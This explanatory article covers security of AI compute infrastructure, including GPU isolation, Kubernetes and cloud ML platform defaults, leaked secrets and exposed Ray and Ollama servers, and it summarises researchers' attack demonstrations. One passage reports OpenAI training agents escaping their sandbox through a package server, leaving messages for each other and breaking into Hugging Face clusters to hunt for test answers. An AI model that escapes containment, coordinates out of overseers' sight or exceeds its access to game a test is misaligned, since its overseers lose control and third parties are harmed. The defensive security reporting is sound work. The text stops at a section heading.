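# Security of AI compute infrastructure: accelerator isolation, separate environments, secrets and network controls for model workloads

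## What AI compute infrastructure consists of and what an attacker wants from it

AI compute infrastructure is the hardware, networks and software on which organisations train AI models and run them for users. Its central component is the accelerator, a chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. The usual accelerator is a GPU (graphics processing unit), most often NVIDIA's, though Google makes its own type, the TPU. Servers, storage and fast networks support the accelerators. Engineers built most of the software that manages this equipment for general cloud computing, to run websites and databases. Most organisations rent at least part of the equipment. A tenant is a customer, team or user who shares infrastructure with others, and much of the subject concerns isolating tenants from one another.

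### One request, from the user to the accelerator and back

Suppose a person asks a question in a chat application whose maker runs an openly published model on rented GPUs. The question travels over the internet to a model endpoint, the network address at which a model accepts requests. In many companies it first passes through an AI gateway, a proxy between applications and several model providers. The gateway checks the application's key, chooses a model and forwards the question under its own key. All the company's applications share the gateway. Whoever administers it can read the prompts that pass through it and usually holds the keys to every provider behind it.

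The serving software, for example the open-source program vLLM, runs behind the endpoint. It splits the question into tokens (fragments of words, each with a number), groups it with other users' questions and controls what the GPU computes. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) divides the GPU's work into two phases. The GPU first processes the entire question in parallel, then produces the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. This cache grows with the conversation and can take up tens of gigabytes of GPU memory per session.

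At this step users share one program, one copy of the weights (the numbers that a model has learned in training) and one pool of GPU memory that holds their conversations side by side. Only the server's bookkeeping keeps the conversations separate. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used a known flaw to run their own code inside vLLM and corrupt that bookkeeping. They replaced the function that looks up which parts of the cache belong to which request with one that always returned the first user's. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same moment, the server greeted both as Alice. The GPU had carried out only its normal operations, but on the wrong person's data. The experiment used two test users on the researchers' own server and did not demonstrate a theft in production. Leaks of this kind can also happen without an attacker, as in 2023,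 when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats.

The code that does this work is large and changes quickly. Shi and colleagues counted 146,000 lines in vLLM and 7,500 changes to it in a year, on top of 2.4 million lines in PyTorch, a library that much AI software depends on. They also counted 31 publicly registered flaws for vLLM, 18 for PyTorch and 439 for TensorFlow, a library not much smaller than PyTorch. These differences probably reflect how hard people have looked for flaws and how each project reports them, more than how safe each library is.

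The serving software usually runs in a container, which gives a program its own view of the operating system, as though it were running alone. According to *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), an image packages all the files that a container needs, a registry stores images, and an orchestrator fetches them and decides which machine will run them. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. (Engineers also use "kernel" for a small program that runs on a GPU.) A flaw in the shared kernel can let a program break out of its container and reach the others.

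Kubernetes is the most common orchestrator. Its control plane is the software that decides what runs where and with what permissions. Containers run in small groups called pods, on worker machines called nodes. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, which work rather like folders, and give each tenant a role, or list of permitted actions, within its own namespace. A program receives its permissions through a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person. A program's secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens it needs to reach other systems.

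These components depend on one another for security. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Secrets*, anyone who may create a pod in a namespace can use it to read every secret in that namespace. Another page, *Multi-tenancy*, ranks authorisation first among the protections of the control plane, because a tenant who can change other tenants' resources can also disable the remaining policies. Tenants who share a cluster therefore rely on its administrators and on default permissions that are often loose.

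A node may be a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor creates virtual machines on a physical server and keeps them apart. Tenants then share the hardware and rely on the hypervisor and the provider who runs it. According to Kubernetes, a container is a weaker boundary than a virtual machine.

The serving software uses the GPU through a driver, the software that lets an operating system control a device. Much of a GPU driver runs inside the kernel, so a flaw there can give an attacker control of the entire machine. Containers on one machine also have to use the same driver, because they share a kernel. Red Hat, which sells software for managing such clusters, gives the example of two tenants who can't share a machine's kernel and both get the driver they need, because one needs version 560 and the other needs 550.

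The question enters the GPU by direct memory access, in which the device reads and writes the computer's memory itself, without the processor copying each byte. A device that can do this could read any tenant's memory, so on servers with virtual machines the hypervisor uses a hardware filter, the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), to confine each GPU to the memory of one virtual machine. The filter does not cover the high-speed links over which GPUs exchange data. Red Hat points out that a tenant with a GPU to itself may still share these links, and that the provider has to divide them separately.

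The answer returns along the same path, token by token, and anyone who controls a layer where the text is readable can alter it as well as read it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the recipient is a coding agent that runs commands without asking its user, so an attacker who alters the answer can run commands on the developer's own machine.

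Which parts of this path to trust depends on the attacker one expects. Shi and colleagues assume that the operating system and hypervisor can be trusted, but that an attacker may have taken over the serving program. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) assumes nearly the reverse: the model's owner controls the virtual machine and everything in it, but the provider's cables, switches and neighbouring machines may be hostile. A defence that works under one set of assumptions can fail entirely under the other.

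### What there is to steal, and who might take it

Of the assets in AI compute infrastructure, the weights least resemble anything in ordinary computing. Training a leading model takes months and millions of dollars of computing, and the result is data that anyone with access can copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Jain and colleagues note that a thief can reuse, adapt or sell access to the copy at almost no further cost. Published security levels for model weights grade defences by how capable a thief they should stop. Jain and colleagues also argue that serving exposes weights more than training does, because a finished model sits unchanged on many rented machines for long periods, while training uses fewer and more tightly run clusters. They offer this as a description of the industry and did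 not measure it. An intruder who can write to the weights could also change the model's behaviour without stealing anything.

User data consists of prompts, answers and cached conversations, which can include medical questions and company documents. Credentials are valuable for the access they give. Everything an attacker can reach after taking one credential or machine is its blast radius, and an AI gateway's keys have a large one. Computing time is also worth money. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, citing an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the hourly price of an NVIDIA H100 GPU on a one-year rental at about $1.95 in May 2025 and $2.65 a year later. At the later price, a server with eight of them is worth about $500 a day to an attacker who uses it without paying. Security researchers call the use of stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense LLMjacking.

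An outsider starts with no access and needs an exposed endpoint, a leaked key or an unpatched flaw. Another tenant already has a paid account on the same machines or network. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research and publishes ratings of GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. At one provider, they ran code across the boundary between two of their own accounts. They set out to report frightening cases, so their article is good evidence that such failures occur, but not of how often they do.

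Insiders work for the customer or for the infrastructure operator. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rates the insider risk higher on a third-party cloud, where a model's developer cannot know or control who has access. Most published severity scores don't reflect this difference because the scoring methods have no way to record it. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single provider key gave root access (unlimited control) on every host.

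A model workload can also be the attacker, when it runs untrusted code or acts as an agent that writes and executes its own commands. It then starts inside the system with a valid identity. Nanos and colleagues reconstruct such a case at OpenAI. In May 2026 an agent in training, which had no internet access, attacked the server from which its sandbox fetched software packages. Other agents began to leave messages for one another on that server, and by 26 May they had found a way through it to the internet. From 9 July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for models and datasets, by uploading malicious dataset descriptions. Two days later they held administrator rights over several of its Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the solutions to a test.

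### What sets AI workloads apart from ordinary cloud computing

An AI company may keep most of its value in a few very large files, whereas an ordinary business spreads its value over many records and systems. An AI company's hardware is also scarce, which encourages sharing. Noor and colleagues find that when each service gets a whole GPU, memory often runs out while computing capacity sits idle, or the reverse. Operators therefore put several tenants on one machine or divide one chip among them, for instance with NVIDIA's MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) feature. Red Hat sells products for this purpose but warns that tenants who take turns on a GPU have no guarantee of full isolation.

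A model workload needs access to the GPU and its privileged driver, which gives it a route from the container towards the kernel that a typical web application doesn't have.

The users also differ, because researchers change code daily, read large datasets and start big jobs at short notice, which makes it hard to keep their permissions narrow. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* argues that even a customer renting an entire data centre needs internal separation, since it still hires and dismisses interns, consultants and academic collaborators.

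Much of what these people run comes from the public internet: libraries, container images and model files. Shi and colleagues counted 244 dynamic libraries imported by vLLM alone. Some model file formats can contain programs as well as data. The vLLM flaw in the Alice and Bob experiment let whoever wrote a malicious model file run code on the server that loaded it.

### Who runs the machines, and who answers for them

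Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle rent out all kinds of computing. Newer companies, called neoclouds, concentrate on GPUs. According to Measured AI, neoclouds grew by serving laboratories that wanted to reserve thousands of connected accelerators for years rather than rent machines by the hour, a demand the general clouds had not designed for.

The newer companies use different designs. CoreWeave runs Kubernetes on bare metal, meaning directly on physical servers with no hypervisor. Instead of a hypervisor, a DPU (data processing unit) in each server filters traffic and separates customers. A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Nebius, another neocloud, runs customers' workloads in virtual machines even when a customer takes all eight GPUs of a server. SemiAnalysis likens this arrangement to Google's.

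General clouds and neoclouds differ more clearly in their security practices, though with exceptions. The four general clouds publish rules for outsiders who report flaws, and Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for reports of the most serious ones. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for such reports. But Azure's NVIDIA driver was below the minimum version on their list in both environments they tested.

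Providers use the term "shared responsibility" for the division of security duties between them and their customers. The more complete the service, the less the customer has to secure. Contracts vary, but the usual division is as follows.

| What the customer rents | The provider secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Building, hardware, network, separation from other customers | Everything on the server, from the operating system up |
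| Virtual machine | The above, plus the host system and hypervisor | Guest operating system, firewall settings, applications, weights, data |
| Managed cluster | Hardware, network, control plane, node operating system, drivers | Container images, workloads, data, most roles and network policies |
| Hosted endpoint | The whole stack, including the model server | Accounts, keys, permissions, the data it sends, the use it makes of answers |

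Bare metal gives the customer the most control but also requires the most work from them. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier laboratories use it and generally give the operator read-only access to their systems. The provider must consider the risk that a customer with full control of a server will tamper with it before the next customer uses it.

For virtual machines, CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the customer responsible for the guest operating system and firewall settings. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* also makes the customer responsible for the weights of any model they install.

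In a managed cluster, the provider and the customer share responsibility for each node. CoreWeave supplies the operating system and the GPU drivers, but the customer chooses the driver version and the date of each system update. A customer's machines can therefore keep running a faulty driver after a fixed one is available, until the faulty version reaches the end of its life and CoreWeave replaces it.

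With a hosted endpoint, the customer never sees the machine, and the remaining question is who else can see the data. AWS's *Data protection* says that for Bedrock, its hosted model service, AWS copies each model maker's software into accounts that only AWS controls, and the makers cannot read customers' prompts or the answers. However, another AWS page says that some models are available only to customers who agree that AWS may keep their data and share it with the maker. Microsoft makes the customer responsible for data, endpoints, accounts and access management in every service.

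Some endpoints depend on a chain of such agreements. On the cluster where Nanos and colleagues crossed from one account to another, they found a prominent company that sells access to open models, directly and through the marketplace OpenRouter. The fault in that cloud had let its other tenants reach the prompts of the company's users, who had no contract with the cloud.

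## Default settings that AI workloads inherit from cloud and serving software

Customers have to secure their own workloads' permissions on almost every kind of rented machine, but they usually start with defaults from the cloud platform or serving software, which apply unless someone changes them. Developers tend to choose defaults that let a new user's first job run without an error. A job with too many permissions runs as well as one with the right permissions, so its owner has no reason to notice the excess until an intruder uses it.

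### How a notebook gets permissions nobody chose

Researchers do much of their work in notebooks, web pages that contain code and run it piece by piece on a rented machine. The code has to read data and save results, so the machine needs an identity that the cloud's storage accepts. Google Cloud's *Service accounts* describes how a machine gets one there.

1. A team switches on the virtual machine service in its project, which is Google's unit for grouping resources. Google creates a default service account for the project.
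2. Someone creates a machine through Google's website or command-line tool. Google attaches the default account unless that person names another account or declines to have one.
3. The account's roles determine what it may do. In older organisations Google usually gave it the Editor role, which can create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services.
4. A program on the machine asks the metadata service for a token. The metadata service is an internal address from which a machine can learn its own name, settings and credentials.
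5. The program presents the token to a storage service, a database or a registry of container images, which checks the account's roles and answers the request.

With this arrangement, nobody has to write a password into the code. But the metadata service can't distinguish the researcher's code from anything else on the machine. A library containing a malicious function, or a model file that runs a program when it loads, can request the same token and send it elsewhere. Such tokens usually expire after about an hour, which limits how long a thief can use them but not what the thief can reach in that time.

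Google also limits each machine through access scopes, an older control that the user sets per machine. An action needs both a role and a scope that allow it. The default scopes let a machine read storage and write logs, along with a few smaller permissions. Google now advises customers to set the widest scope and control access through roles alone. This advice is sound if a team follows all of it, but a team that widens the scope and keeps the default account gives its notebook everything the Editor role allows.

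Google changed part of this in 2024. *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* (De Burgh and Kapoor, 2024) announced that new organisations would no longer give default accounts the Editor role automatically. According to Google Cloud, the rule applies to every organisation created on or after 3 May 2024 and to some created in the three months before. It does not apply to older organisations, which probably include most of Google's large customers. Their administrators have to remove the role themselves, and Google warns that disabling a default account may break applications that depend on it.

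A notebook can also use the permissions of the person who opens it instead of those of the machine's account. Google Cloud's *Create an instance with user credential access* describes this setup, which requires the person's consent and leaves the machine's account to do little more than export logs. This limits the notebook's access if the person has narrow permissions, but a notebook opened by an administrator gets an administrator's access.

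### One notebook under three sets of permissions

In this example, a researcher runs a notebook at a company that joined Google Cloud in 2021 and never changed its defaults. The notebook only has to read test data from one bucket (a named container for files in cloud storage) and save a model's scores in another. The same project also has buckets of model weights and customers' conversations, and a database of sales tables. The answers below assume that nobody has set separate restrictions on the buckets.

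| What code in the notebook tries to do | Default account, default scopes | Default account, full scope | Dedicated account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Save the scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the weights or conversations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overwrite the weights | No | Yes | No |
| Copy the sales tables | No | Yes | No |
| Start more GPU machines | No | Yes | No |

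With the default settings, the notebook can read customers' conversations but can't save its own results. Datadog's *Instances should use a non-default service account* confirms that the default account can read every bucket in the project even with the default scopes. The researcher can fix the failed save most quickly by allowing the full scope, but that also lets any code in the notebook replace the weights or start expensive machines on the company's account. Google's scopes also don't apply to programs that connect through gRPC, a common protocol between services, so the refusals in the default-scopes column may not hold for those programs.

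The last column follows the setup in Google Cloud's *Change the attached service account*, which uses a new account with the full scope and roles for only the resources it needs. Here the account needs permission to read files in the test bucket and create files in the scores bucket. An intruder could still copy the test data and submit false scores, but could not use the notebook's token on the rest of the project. However, someone has to write these roles and revise them whenever the task changes, and researchers change tasks often.

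### Identities that managed platforms bring with them

Managed training platforms add identities that the customer didn't create. Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform), acts through service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages inside a customer's project. According to Google Cloud's *Custom service account*, a training job with the customer's own code runs by default as one of these, the Custom Code Service Agent.

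Unit 42's *ModeLeak* shows how much that agent could reach. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products. In their own test project, the researchers started with only the permission to create training jobs. Their job fetched the agent's token from the metadata service, and with that token it could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them.

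The team then deployed a malicious model. It ran under a different identity, whose read-only permissions still let it download every other model deployed in the project, along with adapters, the small sets of extra weights that hold the results of a customer's fine-tuning. Google's console had disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models, but the files were in buckets that the malicious model could read. Google fixed both problems. Its documentation now says that a deployed model's default identity can read the model's own files, and that customers should not rely on that identity for any other access.

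The identity behind training jobs kept broad permissions. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), who work for the security vendor XM Cyber, examined Vertex AI's managed version of Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. They found that a user with Vertex AI's read-only Viewer role could follow a link in Google's console to a command line on the cluster's main machine, with root access. From there, the user could get the Custom Code Service Agent's token from the metadata service and use it to read and write storage and BigQuery data. The token's scopes blocked attempts to take over other identities. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change the service.

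AI agents on Vertex AI had a similar default. For *Double Agents*, Unit 42 built an agent whose tool requested a token from the metadata service. The token let its holder read every bucket in the customer's project and download private container images belonging to Google. Customers could not edit the token's scopes, which included Gmail and Google Drive, but the agent lacked the roles to use those services. Google's security team confirmed that the agent's identity could not alter the images other customers run. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to supply their own service account.

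When a customer runs a model over a large batch of stored data, Vertex AI uses its service agent to reach storage and BigQuery, even if the customer has configured a custom account.

SageMaker, the AWS platform for building and training models, had a comparable default. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reports that the role that notebooks run under, which SageMaker's Quick Setup creates, could read and write every bucket in the customer's account. Aqua, which sells cloud security, points out that this access also exposes the scripts and templates that AWS services keep in buckets.

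Aqua's researchers demonstrated the risk with a malicious model on Hugging Face. SageMaker ran a script that came with the model even when the user had set an option to refuse remote code, because that option controls Hugging Face's software, not SageMaker's. The script planted a back door in jobs on Glue, AWS's data-preparation service, so that the next job would leak Glue's credentials. An attacker with Glue's permissions could then alter the templates administrators use to build infrastructure, which would create an administrator role if someone with permission to create roles deployed the altered template.

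AWS told Aqua that its services were operating as expected, but later narrowed the default roles in SageMaker, Glue and a third service and emailed affected customers. Older roles keep their broad permissions until customers edit them. Ray's installer for AWS also created a role with full access to storage. Aqua wrote to Ray's security team but had received no reply by publication. Aqua suggests that developers choose such roles to avoid breaking anything, and so that users don't have to list the storage buckets they need.

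Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* notes that Quick Setup also grants a standard policy that includes permissions over Cognito, the AWS service that manages users' logins for applications.

SageMaker's older type of notebook also gives its users root access by default, according to AWS's documentation, though the customer can turn it off. Google Cloud's *Create a Vertex AI Workbench instance* lists root access as a checkbox on the form for a new notebook. An intruder with root access can alter any file on the machine and disable its monitoring, but access to cloud storage depends on the notebook's role. A notebook with root access and a narrow role is therefore usually safer than one with a broad role and no root access.

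Azure Machine Learning gives every workspace its own identity. Microsoft used to assign that identity the Contributor role, roughly equivalent to Google's Editor, over the resource group containing the workspace. Since November 2024, identities for new workspaces have received a narrower role. In 2025 the security vendor Orca found that anyone who could write to a workspace's storage account could change the scripts that start its training pipelines, and so run code with the pipeline's permissions. Microsoft said this was by design, because it treats access to the storage account as access to the machine, but it clarified its documentation and changed the service to run a saved copy of the scripts.

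All these researchers work for companies that sell protection against what they found, and they tested accounts they controlled. Their work is strong evidence of what the defaults allowed, but it doesn't show that criminals have exploited those defaults.

### Bucket names that an outsider can guess

The attacks above require some foothold in the victim's project, but an attacker who can predict a bucket name may not need one. No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, so if software builds a default name from facts an outsider can find, the outsider can create the bucket first.

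*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in how Google's Python library for Vertex AI chose a default storage bucket. When a user uploaded a model without naming a bucket, the library built a name from the project's identifier and the region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. If an attacker had already created the bucket, the library uploaded the model there. The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service agent read it, and Hadad's automated replacement started in about 0.8 seconds. The replacement ran the attacker's code when Google's servers loaded it, because pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can contain executable code.

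The attack worked only on projects that did not yet have a default bucket in that region, so new users of the platform were the most exposed. Hadad, of Unit 42, reported it on 5 March 2026. Google gave the report its highest priority and severity ratings and completed the fix on 15 April, in version 1.148.0 of the library. Customers install the library themselves, so anyone who still uses an affected version remains at risk.

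Google responded very differently to Shparaga and Hasson, telling them that the behavior they reported was "working as intended." This is probably because Hadad's attack let one customer run code in another's project, while theirs let a user exceed the permissions granted within a single project. Customers can't assume that a platform's defaults provide firm boundaries between their own teams.

AWS services use predictable names too. Aqua lists the naming patterns for five services. SageMaker's pattern is the service name, the region and the customer's account number.

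### How many organisations leave the defaults in place

Scans by security companies show that many customers keep these default settings. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*, based on cloud workloads that its products scanned between December 2022 and November 2024, found that 91% of organisations that had set up SageMaker had root access enabled on at least one notebook. Of those that had set up Vertex AI notebooks, 77% had at least one that ran under the default service account. Orca's *2024 State of AI Security Report*, based on scans between January and August 2024, found that 98% of organisations had not disabled root access for their SageMaker notebooks and that 45% of SageMaker buckets had the default type of name.

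Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments* attributes the pattern to providers building one service on top of another, which it compares to the game Jenga. For example, a Vertex AI notebook runs on an ordinary virtual machine and inherits that machine's default account.

These are percentages of organisations, so one with 200 notebooks counts in full even if only one notebook has root access. Tenable's 77% doesn't show how many of the default accounts held the Editor role, which is what makes them dangerous, and much of the data predates Google's change. Both companies also sampled users of their own scanners, who may not resemble other organisations. The figures show that most of the organisations surveyed left at least one of these defaults in place, but they are much weaker evidence of what an intruder could reach in a typical one.

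Customers of AWS's Bedrock have no machine to configure, so the setting that matters is access to the buckets that hold their training data. Tenable's *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* reports that 14% of organisations using Bedrock had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one such bucket, and that 5% had at least one with overly broad permissions. A bucket without the block is not necessarily public, so the 14% figure does not measure how many organisations had exposed data. An outsider who can write to one of these buckets could corrupt the training data.

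Only one of these surveys compares AI workloads with others. According to KBI.Media's *Tenable Finds AI Workloads Driving New Cloud Security Challenges*, 70% of AI workloads had at least one unrepaired critical flaw, against 50% of other workloads. Neglect could explain the difference, but AI workloads also tend to include more third-party software, and so more places for a known flaw to occur.

### What every Kubernetes pod receives

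By default, Kubernetes places a service-account token as a file in every pod, including those that run model workloads, so that programs can contact the control plane. It does this even if the programs don't need that access. In a cluster with standard authorisation rules, the default account can do very little. The danger usually arises when an administrator gives that account extra permissions to make one tool work, because every other pod in the namespace that uses the account gains them too.

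Since version 1.22, released in 2021, Kubernetes has given pods tokens that expire and that stop working once the pod is deleted. Before that, a stolen token could remain valid indefinitely. Administrators can also configure Kubernetes not to place a token in pods that don't need one.

The pod network is also open by default, so any pod can connect to any other in the cluster, including pods in other tenants' namespaces. Administrators can block these connections with default-deny network policies, but they have to add them to each cluster, and the policies have no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces them.

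A pod can often reach its node's metadata service too and use the node's cloud identity, unless the operator blocks the route. De Burgh and Kapoor point out that Google's managed Kubernetes service uses the same default account as ordinary virtual machines. In an older organisation, a model server in a pod may therefore hold the same Editor role as the notebook in the example above.

### Ray and Ollama: software without a login

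An open network matters most for software that runs commands from anyone who can connect to it. For years, the interface through which users submit jobs to Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the whole cluster. Security researchers registered this as a flaw in 2023 (CVE-2023-48022), but Ray's main developer, Anyscale, disputed it. The company argued that Ray exists to run its users' code on many machines, so security has to come from the network around the cluster. In its documentation, Anyscale told operators to run Ray only on a trusted network and only with trusted code.

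The argument is reasonable for a cluster that only one team can reach, since a login would not restrain a user who is already allowed to run anything. It fails when someone opens the interface to the internet, or when the "trusted" network is an open pod network shared with other tenants. The dispute also made the flaw easier to miss, because some security scanners don't report flaws that the developer contests.

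In *ShadowRay* (2024), Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running applications, found that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months and had compromised hundreds of them. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, and the clusters also exposed database passwords, cloud keys and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts. Anyscale responded with a tool that lets operators check whether their cluster is open to the internet.

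In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* described a second campaign, this time with attackers using compromised clusters to find and attack others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. These are counts of exposed servers, not break-ins. That same month, Ray's developers released version 2.52, which can require a token from anyone who connects, but only if the operator turns this protection on.

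Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, has a safer default. It has no login either, but it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Its developers designed it for one person at one machine, where a password would add little. Ollama becomes exposed when a user changes one setting, perhaps to reach the model from another device, or runs it in a container that accepts outside connections. The developers have kept this design and leave logins to any proxy the user puts in front of it.

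Many Ollama users evidently add no proxy. SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys published the widest count in *Silent Brothers* (2026), having observed 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. More than half were on home and office broadband or similar connections, outside the reach of most corporate security teams. Nearly half offered tool calling, which lets a model trigger actions in other software, so an outsider might be able to trigger those actions as well as use the computing time for free.

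The total covers every address seen during those months. Home connections often change address, so it probably counts some computers more than once. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations, which is a better estimate of how many were open on an ordinary day. In September 2025, Cisco researchers searched Shodan, a public index of internet-connected devices, and found about 1,100 Ollama servers. Roughly a fifth of them had a model loaded and ready to respond to anyone.

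## How model workloads store and receive secrets

The metadata service gives a program access to one cloud without a password. Most model workloads also use services outside that cloud, and many of these accept only secrets, such as passwords or keys. Each secret has to be delivered to the program, and copies tend to remain in the places it passes through.

### What a model workload carries

An application that answers questions about a company's documents needs a key for the model provider, a key for the document storage, and a password for its database. A training job may also carry most of the other secrets in this table.

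| Secret | What it opens | Where copies often end up |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key | Paid calls to a model | Environment variables, gateway databases |
| Storage key | Training data, weights, saved results | Notebooks, configuration files |
| Registry token | Private container images | Build servers |
| Model-hub token | Private models and datasets, for example on Hugging Face | Notebooks, container images |
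| Database string | A database's address, user name and password in one line | Configuration files, environment variables |
| Experiment-tracking key | Records of training runs, sometimes with saved models | Notebooks, launch scripts |

Developers most often deliver secrets through environment variables, named settings that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. This keeps secrets out of the source code and lets the same code run with different secrets in testing and in production. Hosting platforms let customers enter these variables on a settings page, so the platforms have to keep a copy in a database.

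Container images can retain a secret after a developer deletes it. An image consists of layers, roughly one per build step, and a later layer can hide a file without removing it from an earlier one. If a developer copies a key into an image and deletes it in the next step, anyone who can download the image can still recover the key. Notebooks can also expose secrets because they save the output of code along with the code. A researcher who prints settings that include keys while debugging may later share the notebook with the keys still in it.

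Programs also write their settings to logs, especially when they crash, and attackers can make them do so. The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub to extract secrets from private projects through the logs of GitHub's automation service. The attackers planted more than 13,500 branches (parallel versions of a project) across 850 accounts.

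### Why any code in a process can read its secrets

An operating system keeps processes, the programs it is running, apart from one another, but it doesn't separate the code inside a process. When a process starts, the system copies the environment variables into its memory, and any function running there can access them, including functions in libraries the developer has never read.

Any program that the process starts normally inherits its environment variables. Linux also presents each process's starting environment as a file that the administrator, and usually other programs run by the same user, can read. In a container, the main program is usually process 1, so an intruder knows which file to open.

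A developer can put the secret in a separate file instead, which keeps it out of inherited settings and many crash reports. But the program needs permission to open that file, so malicious code inside the program can open it too.

### How many keys leak, and how long they keep working

GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it detected 28.65 million new secrets in 2025 that developers had published on GitHub by accident. Of these, 1,275,105 belonged to AI services, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets of all kinds grew by 34% and public code changes by 43%, so leaks per change fell slightly overall, but leaks of AI-service secrets per change rose by about a quarter.

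Leaked keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek rose more than twentyfold, to about 113,000. Hugging Face tokens leaked more than 130,000 times, about as often as the year before. Leaks of keys for Weights & Biases, an experiment-tracking service, rose by 200%. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. It attributes many of these to setup guides that tell users to put the key directly in the file.

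These are counts of detected leaks, and many of the keys no longer work. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of the secrets in MCP files were valid, or about one in eleven. But keys that nobody revokes can keep working for years. More than 64% of a set of secrets that worked in 2022 still worked when the company retested them in January 2026. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) reports only working credentials, found in a scan of 7.25 million public projects on Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub.

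Attackers search the same places automatically. Entro, which sells security for machine identities, leaked AWS keys on purpose for *LLMjacking in the Wild*, and in one case a script used a key less than ten minutes later. Deleting a leaked key from a public file will often be too late, so the owner has to revoke the key.

### How a workload can receive a short-lived token

A workload can't leak a permanent key it never holds, but without one it needs another way to prove its identity. The platform that started it can supply that proof. Suppose an evaluation job in a Kubernetes cluster has to read a model's weights from a bucket at a separate cloud provider. Cloud identity federation lets that provider accept identities issued elsewhere, and the exchange works as follows.

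1. An administrator registers the cluster with the cloud as a trusted issuer of identities and writes a rule that lets the job's service account read one bucket.
2. When the job starts, Kubernetes places a signed token in its pod. The token contains the name of the service account, the service that should receive the token and an expiry time.
3. The job sends this token to the cloud's token service.
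4. The token service checks the signature with the cluster's public key, checks the recipient and the expiry time, and looks for a rule that matches the service account.
5. It returns a second token that can read the bucket and do nothing else. On AWS this can last from fifteen minutes to twelve hours, with one hour as the default.
6. The job's software repeats the exchange before the token expires, so the job can run for days.

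Nobody has to create, copy or replace a key for the bucket. But if an administrator saves time by making the rule in the first step accept any service account in the cluster, every pod can read the weights.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying programs across several clouds and an organisation's own machines. SPIRE, its most widely used implementation, runs an agent on every machine, which first proves the machine's identity to a central server. A program then contacts the agent without presenting any secret. The agent uses the operating system to identify the calling process, looks up details such as its container image and service account, and compares them with a list that administrators maintain. If they match, the program receives a certificate that usually lasts an hour or less. Two programs can use these certificates to authenticate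 each other before they exchange data. An intruder with root access to a machine can imitate any program on it, because the agent relies on information from the operating system.

Some services accept neither kind of identity and require a permanent key. A secret manager can store that key, check the identity of each program that requests it and record every request. Some managers can also create a separate database login for each program and delete it after a set time. With a permanent provider key, the manager reduces the number of stored copies and makes the key easier to replace, but the program still has the key in memory while using it. Many teams have the manager write the key into an environment variable, which brings back most of the earlier problem.

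A cloud's key-management service can hold a main encryption key that never leaves it. The owner encrypts each file of model weights with its own data key and stores that key next to the file in a form that only the main key can decrypt. To open the file, the workload sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the workload's identity and returns a usable copy. Someone who uses stolen credentials to copy the storage bucket can't read the files unless those credentials also let them call the key-management service. A stricter arrangement releases the data key only after attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed report of the firmware and software it is running.

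None of these methods stops an attacker who still controls the workload. The attacker's code has the workload's identity, so it can request a new token whenever the old one expires, get the provider key from the secret manager or have the weights decrypted. With short-lived tokens, though, copies in old logs and images are useless, and an intruder loses access soon after being removed from the workload. The intruder also has to keep returning to the machine for new tokens, and the owner may be watching it. The narrow permissions in the rule often matter more than the expiry time, since an hour is long enough to copy a bucket.

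### Why an AI gateway concentrates the risk

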